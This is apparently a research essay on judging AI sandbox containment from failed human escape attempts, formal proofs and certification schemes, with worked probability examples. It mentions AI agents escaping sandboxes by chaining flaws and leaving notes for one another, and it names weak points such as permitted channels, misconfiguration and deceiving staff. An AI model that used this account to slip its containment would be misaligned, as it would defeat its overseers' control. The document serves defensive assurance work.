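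Developers could estimate r by giving people and an AI the same set of flawed containments. Suppose that, out of 12, the people escape from 8 and the AI escapes from 8, but only 4 are the same. The people's detection power is 8 / 12 = 67%. At that power, their failure to escape the real containment would lower a 50% belief that it can be escaped to 25%. But they found only half of what the AI found, so r is 50%, and the belief that the AI can escape should fall only to 33%. SandboxEscapeBench can't supply this estimate as it stands, because experts expect to exploit each of its flaws within two hours. A useful set would include flaws that human reviewers had overlooked for years.

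Some boundaries should have a high r. One kind is a barrier small enough for people to examine completely, such as a machine with no network hardware and a single channel that accepts a short list of messages. An AI's breadth of knowledge gives it less of an advantage there because there is little to know. Another kind depends on a simple question of configuration, such as whether a connection is open, which a person can answer as reliably as a model.

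Testers can also raise r by using AI, as Yibelo's team did, but their model should be at least as capable as the one the developer wants to contain. For a developer's newest model, the only model that capable may be the new model itself, in which case the developer has to run the dangerous test inside a second containment that no equally capable attacker has tried to escape.

An easier option is to make the AI's situation more like the test. A human campaign typically involves one attacker, a few weeks at most, and no help from earlier attempts. A developer can give an agent similar limits by restricting how long it runs, wiping its environment after each use, and keeping it off services shared with other agents. Trail of Bits recommends the first two, and OpenAI has since removed the shared package server from the environment. An agent working alone for an hour in a fresh sandbox is much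 closer to the attacker that a human campaign simulates than one of 10,000 agents that can leave each other notes.

Even then, a report of the result should name the models it is meant to cover. A professional's failure to escape in March 2026 was reasonable evidence about the models in SandboxEscapeBench's first round, none of which had solved a scenario the experts graded 4 or 5. By April the same failure was much weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, although the containment had not changed.

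## Combining failed attempts and formal analysis in one safety argument

A developer who wants to claim that an agent can't escape usually has some formal analysis, a few failed escape attempts and several gaps in the evidence. The two kinds of evidence complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Analysts can list the escape routes and close some of them completely, as long as their assumptions hold. Testers can check those assumptions on the real machine and attack the routes that the analysts couldn't close.

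### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense asked for both kinds of evidence in its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, nicknamed the Orange Book. To reach the top class, A1, a developer had to model the security policy formally, prove the model consistent, and show that a formal specification of the system matched the model. The criteria required only a manual comparison between the specification and the source code, because code proofs had turned out to be so difficult. Testers could use that comparison to focus their attacks on the step that had no proof.

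The guidelines for testing teams set minimum efforts, which rose with the class of system:

| Division | Smallest team | Attacks designed for this system | Hands-on time | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 2 people | 5 | 20 hours in total | 1–3 months |
| B | 3 people | 15 | 30 hours each | 2–4 months |
| A (top) | 3 people | 25 | 50 hours each | 3–6 months |

Even the top division requires a minimum of only 150 hours of testing. Participants in DARPA's FETT contest spent about 1,300 hours per flaw found, and at that rate a 150-hour test would find nothing 89% of the time. The 150 hours exclude the time the team spent studying the design and the code, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, an A1 rating probably depended more on the analysis than on the attacks.

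The Orange Book's limit on hidden channels is outdated. It treats a channel that leaks less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but at about that rate a 256-bit encryption key could leak in a little over four minutes.

### Points for effort

The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, rates the effort an attack requires. Evaluators search the developer's design documents for possible flaws, then devise and run a test for each one. If a test shows that a suspected flaw isn't there, evaluators following the current manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), must work out whether the error was in their own analysis or in the developer's documents. Using a failed attack to recheck the analysis is more useful than simply recording a pass.

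Evaluators score an attack by adding up points for five things it needs. Suppose a human expert escapes from a sandbox after three weeks of work with the company's confidential source code. The second column shows the score for the same escape if an AI model later lets someone with no expertise repeat the whole effort in a day.

| What the attack needs | Expert, three weeks | Novice with an AI model, one day |
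| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 7 |
| Access | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (High) | 8 (Basic) |

Attacks that need 14 to 19 points count as Moderate and those that need 20 to 24 as High. If a 21-point attack succeeded, the product would lose the top rating but could keep the one below, which requires resistance to attackers of Moderate potential. After the AI model appears, the product would lose every rating because of the same flaw. If the model is unreleased, evaluators might class it as bespoke equipment, which would add 7 points and raise the total from 8 to 15. Because the points measure how scarce the attacker's resources are, a rating given before a new model came out may be much too high afterwards.

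The manual also lets evaluators discount an attack that takes longer than the opportunity lasts, such as a two-week attack on a key that changes every week. A developer who wipes an agent's environment every hour could make a similar argument, as long as agents can't leave each other notes.

This system turns a failed attack into a claim with a stated limit, which is a big improvement on "experts tried and failed". But it doesn't measure how often the evaluators would have found a flaw. Its point values are, in the manual's words, "not mathematically proven". Evaluators don't have to test attacks above the level they are certifying, and they report harder flaws only if they happen to notice them. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification body, evaluators typically won't recognise a possible flaw if it needs very high attack potential.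 An empty list of leftover flaws is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Combinations of flaws are another weak spot. According to the manual, one flaw can make another easier to exploit, so a group of flaws may deserve a worse rating than any of them alone. In slides from May, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, lists multi-part attacks as "not really considered". The agent that Trail of Bits tested combined four flaws in its last escape.

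The same slides compare the manual with a version for smartcards that scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. Separate scores would suit AI agents better, because one agent may need days to find a way out that thousands of others can copy in minutes.

### When test evidence and a proof multiply

A Common Criteria rating isn't a probability, so a developer can't combine it numerically with other evidence. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give a simple rule for combining test evidence with formal evidence in one case.

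Littlewood and Rushby's model comes from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it fault-free, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. They call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs.

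Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system is imperfect. The reactor fails to shut down only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. That gives

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

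The two probabilities can be multiplied because the simple system either has a fault or doesn't, and learning that the complex system has just failed doesn't change the probability that it does. The failure probabilities of two ordinary systems can't simply be multiplied, because such systems tend to fail on the same hard demands.

People can still doubt something that the two systems have in common, such as a sensor or the engineers' understanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby give this doubt its own probability, C, and assume that everything fails if it is justified:

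P(both fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

With plausible values of one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for p_A and one in 100 for p_B, the bound is about two in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so more testing or a better proof could at most halve the bound.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel. The one that appeared healthier was in control, but it could no longer send commands. A separate component detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its signal because the designers had programmed it to accept that signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure of both the fuel control and its backup to one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health.

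For containment, the product applies when an agent has to get past two barriers in a row. Suppose all outgoing traffic passes through a large commercial filter and then a small verified gateway. If the filter misses one attempt in 1,000 and the gateway has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that an attempt gets out is at most one in 100,000, plus whatever the developer allows for shared causes of failure.

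An attacker weakens the filter's half of this argument. Littlewood and Rushby require tests that match real operation, but an agent, unlike a reactor, might search for inputs that the filter handles badly. It can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent one in 1,000 chance of beating the filter, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of beating it at least once, and the bound rises to 0.63%. The bound can't exceed 1%, the chance that the gateway is imperfect, because a perfect gateway stops every attempt. Against a persistent attacker, then, the gateway's proof provides nearly all of the long-run assurance.

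This calculation also needs a gateway simple enough that it could believably be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, stress that the simple product holds only in such special cases. A proof alone doesn't establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof as a reason to lower p_B, and suggest that values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for well-analysed software.

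Assessors who can't give exact values can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a rule Littlewood developed with another colleague. If they are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, they can be 85% confident that the product is below one in 100 million.

### Reasoning from a partial belief

An assessor might be 90% sure that a campaign has less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping, but have no view about how likely escape is otherwise. Bayes' rule needs a complete prior distribution, so the assessor may be tempted to fill the gap with a convenient assumption.

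Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from "the inevitability of uncertainty" and study what can be concluded from a claim and a stated level of confidence in it. This work led to conservative Bayesian inference, which uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with the assessor's statement gives the most pessimistic answer.

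Before any testing, the worst possibility is that the unexplained 10% stands for a containment that fails every time. The chance that the first campaign escapes is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1%

Almost all of this comes from the 10% doubt, so tightening the claim from one in 1,000 to one in a million would barely change it.

Failed campaigns rule out a containment that always fails. Suppose the doubtful 10% stands for a containment that each campaign escapes with probability q. After n failures, the chance that the next campaign escapes is

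[0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

and the conservative answer uses whichever q makes this largest:

| Failed campaigns | Worst-case q | Chance that the next campaign escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 51% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.3% |

The first failed escape attempt strengthens the safety argument considerably, even on the most pessimistic reading. As more attempts fail, the worst case shifts to increasingly rare successes, which the completed campaigns were most likely to miss. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* applies similar reasoning to a system with two independently developed channels.

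These figures apply only to one more campaign of the same kind, not to an AI that searches differently or to a thousand attempts in a row. A 10% doubt may also be too small. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as evidence that a thorough and costly advance assessment can be badly wrong.

### Writing down the doubts

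If most of the remaining risk comes from doubt, a safety argument should state those doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, describes a method for doing this. It reports that conventional safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but were working poorly for machine learning and security. To address this, the method includes an active search for *defeaters*, which are recorded reasons to doubt part of the argument. Assessors also build counter-cases, arguments for the opposite conclusion, to reduce their bias towards the answer they want.

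As *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains, a defeater can be rebutting or undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support it. For the claim that an agent can't leave through a permitted channel, the record might include these:

| Doubt | Type | What could resolve it |
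| --- | --- | --- |
| A tester moved a file out, but the organisers didn't count it | Rebutting | Fix the channel and test again |
| The tester attacked a copy of the system | Undercutting | Compare the copy's settings with the live machine's |
| Nobody knows how often this tester succeeds | Undercutting | Run a positive control |
| The tester never tried one of the permitted destinations | Undercutting | Test it or block it |

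Most doubts about a null result are undercutting ones, and each suggests a task for the developer, so a list of them is more useful than a single confidence score. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries the method on an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the argument is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, but the evidence for it has a defeater. The developer must show that the defeater is mistaken, reduce its effect, or accept it as a residual doubt. The paper assumes, for illustration, that the doubt is minor, because it concerns how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it can. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, assessors ignore minor doubts when they weigh the evidence.

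Ignoring one small doubt is reasonable, but a long argument may contain many. With twenty independent doubts, each with a 2% chance of being justified, there is a 33% chance that at least one is. The paper also notes that Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, so its users must choose their own threshold.

### Three routes out of one sandbox

A small example shows how the pieces combine. Suppose analysts have found three possible routes out of a sandbox and have estimated the chance that each one is open:

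- **Isolation.** The kernel has a proof, with a 2% chance that one of its assumptions is false.
- **A permitted network channel.** The agent needs it to work. Nobody has tested it, and the estimate is 50%.
- **Configuration.** There is a 10% chance that somebody has left a connection open or a protection switched off.

An agent needs only one open route, so the rule for two barriers in a row doesn't apply here. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

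1 − (0.98 × 0.50 × 0.90) = 55.9%

The table shows how different kinds of work change that figure. The campaigns have the same 60% detection power and 20% shared blind spot as in the earlier single-route calculations.

| Work done | Isolation | Channel | Configuration | At least one open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original proof | 2% | 50% | 10% | 55.9% |
| Confirm every assumption of the isolation proof | 0% | 50% | 10% | 55.0% |
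| One failed campaign on the channel | 2% | 28.6% | 10% | 37.0% |
| Five failed campaigns on the channel, with the blind spot | 2% | 16.7% | 10% | 26.5% |
| Proof of a simpler channel | 2% | 5% | 10% | 16.2% |
| The same proof, and a check of the live settings | 2% | 5% | 1% | 7.8% |

One ordinary campaign against the channel lowers the total by 19 percentage points. A proof is a stronger kind of evidence, but perfecting the isolation proof lowers the total by less than one point, because isolation already contributed little to it.

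A proof that the channel is secure would be stronger evidence than five failed campaigns, if it's possible. For that proof to be feasible, a developer would probably have to replace the channel with something much simpler, such as a gateway that accepts only a short list of messages. If the agent needs to download arbitrary software packages, the failed campaigns may be the best evidence available.

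Once the risk from the channel is down to 5%, configuration becomes the largest risk. Checking the live settings, which might take an engineer an afternoon, could then cut the total risk from 16.2% to 7.8%. If the developer instead paid for another campaign against the isolation, with 60% power, and it failed, the total would fall only to 15.2%.

### If the routes share a cause

The 55.9% figure assumes that the three routes are open or closed independently. They may not be, because one engineer might maintain the list of permitted destinations, the machine's settings and the hardware description that the proof relies on.

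If the three estimates already allow for that engineer's mistakes, the dependence doesn't raise the total. When one mistake tends to open several routes at once, the bad cases overlap, and the chance that at least one route is open falls towards 50%, the largest single estimate. Whatever the dependence, that chance can't exceed 62%, the sum of the estimates. A developer who distrusts the independence assumption can therefore add the estimates instead. With the proved channel, that gives 2 + 5 + 10 = 17%, slightly more than the 16.2% calculated by assuming independence.

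The real danger is a shared cause that none of the estimates includes. Suppose there's a 5% chance that the engineer has misunderstood the network in a way that opens everything. With the proved channel, the total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.162 = 20.4%

Shared causes of failure are more harmful when the barriers are meant to back each other up, as the list of approved destinations and the traffic filter are in the earlier attack tree.

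If a tester escapes through the channel because the engineer misread a setting, the developer should repair the channel. Because the same misunderstanding could also have affected the configuration, the developer should raise the estimated risk of a configuration error too, until somebody else has checked it.

### Ways to get the combination wrong

It is easy to count one campaign several times. Suppose a tester divides three weeks equally between the three original routes. If three weeks on one route gives 60% power and the chance of success per week is constant, one week gives 26%, and a null result lowers the total from 55.9% to 47.6%. Treating the result as a 60%-power test of each route would wrongly lower the total to 32.2%. Spending all three weeks on the channel would have lowered the total from 55.9% to 37.0%. Kaur recommends that AI evaluators register their categories of harm,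 sampling plans and decision criteria before they test. For an escape attempt, the equivalent would be to write down in advance which routes a null result will count towards and how much time each one gets.

Another mistake is to have testers work only from the analysts' list. If there is a fourth route that nobody listed, with a 10% chance of being open, the 16.2% should be 24.6%, and testers who keep to the list will never discover this. Common Criteria evaluators may run extra tests that aren't in their plan. Planned tests can't check whether the plan is complete, so a sponsor could reserve perhaps a fifth of a campaign for unplanned exploration, although this lowers the power of the planned tests.

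Results also go out of date. A Common Criteria evaluation applies to one version of a product in one configuration, and evaluators have to confirm that they are testing that one. Containments for AI agents change often. If each fortnightly update has a 1% chance of opening a new route, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 23%, and last year's failed attempts provide no evidence about that route. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines labels such as "proven-in-use" and "stress-tested", which people use to support claims about a system in a given environment, and calculates conservative bounds from claims of improvement together with statistical evidence. A developer's statement that a new sandbox is "at least as strong as the old one" is a claim of improvement and needs its own evidence.

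Software can help keep the argument up to date. Engineers on DARPA's helicopter project used a tool called Resolute, which builds a safety argument from a model of the system's design. Cofer and colleagues describe the claim that the aircraft obeys only unmodified commands from the ground station. One part of this claim concerns the encryption, and the other concerns whether commands pass through the decryption component before anything acts on them. Resolute traces the second part through the design and updates the argument whenever the design changes. A developer could attach each failed attempt to the components it tested, so that a change to any of them marks the result as out of date. This would still miss a change to the live machine that nobody recorded in the model.

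The last error is to treat a proof about one part of the system as a proof about the whole. In the three-route example, the statement "the sandbox's isolation is formally verified" is true in every row of the table, including the one with a 55.9% chance of an open route. A company that published only that statement would be telling the truth, but most readers would be left far too confident in the containment.

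### What AI developers report

Published AI safety reports rarely contain enough information to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. The documents concern harmful outputs, not escapes, but a reader needs the same figures to weigh a failed escape attempt.

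An exact figure can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Kaur calculates, with 95% confidence, that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts produce a harmful response. Nobody outside the company can calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is what matters to users. A report on escape attempts could have the same problem if it switched between counting testers and counting attempts.

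Reports on containment are somewhat better. The UK AI Security Institute published attempt counts and token budgets for its container benchmark. Anthropic gave the total number of runs when it disclosed its incidents, but that total is hard to use without knowing how many of those runs were on machines with an open connection. Kaur thinks the evaluation programmes at METR and the UK AI Security Institute, along with Anthropic's safety policy, focus more on whether results generalise than on whether the tests are large enough or resemble real use.

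No developer appears to have published a safety argument that gives a likelihood ratio for a failed human escape attempt. The positive control needed to estimate one is usually missing. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes the control and its result, the number of independent trials, and the strongest claim they support. Developers could add most of this to an existing report with little effort, but the control would take substantial work.

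### Wording that a result supports

Kaur ranks claims by how much evidence they need, and claims based on failed escape attempts can be ranked the same way. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding an open route if one exists, and the teams' misses are independent. One failed campaign is then enough to claim that the odds of an open route have at least halved, and three are enough to claim a tenfold reduction. But if there is a 20% chance that all the teams would miss an open route for the same reason, no number of similar teams would justify the tenfold claim.

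| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One failed campaign, no control | "One tester with this access did not get out in three weeks" | "The sandbox is secure against experts" |
| One failed campaign, power of 60% | "The odds that this route is open are 60% lower than before" | "This route is closed" |
| Five failed campaigns, 20% blind spot | "The odds that this route is open are 80% lower" | "The odds are 99% lower" |
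| Proof of the isolation | "If the listed assumptions hold, no program can break the isolation in the ways the proof covers" | "The agent can't get out" |
| Estimates for every listed route | "We put the chance that a listed route is open at 16%" | "The chance of escape is 16%" |

A full statement also describes the test's conditions and limits. Suppose that three out of five comparable testers had escaped from a copy of the sandbox with a known flaw, so their estimated power is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval that goes down to about 15%. The developer could then write: "One tester had the agent's access, the source code and three weeks, but failed to escape through the package channel of version 41. We have lowered our odds that a person could escape through this channel by 60%, and the control test supports a reduction of at least 15%. The tester did not examine the live configuration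 or try to deceive staff. We will repeat the test when the channel changes, and we have not yet estimated how well the result applies to our newest model."
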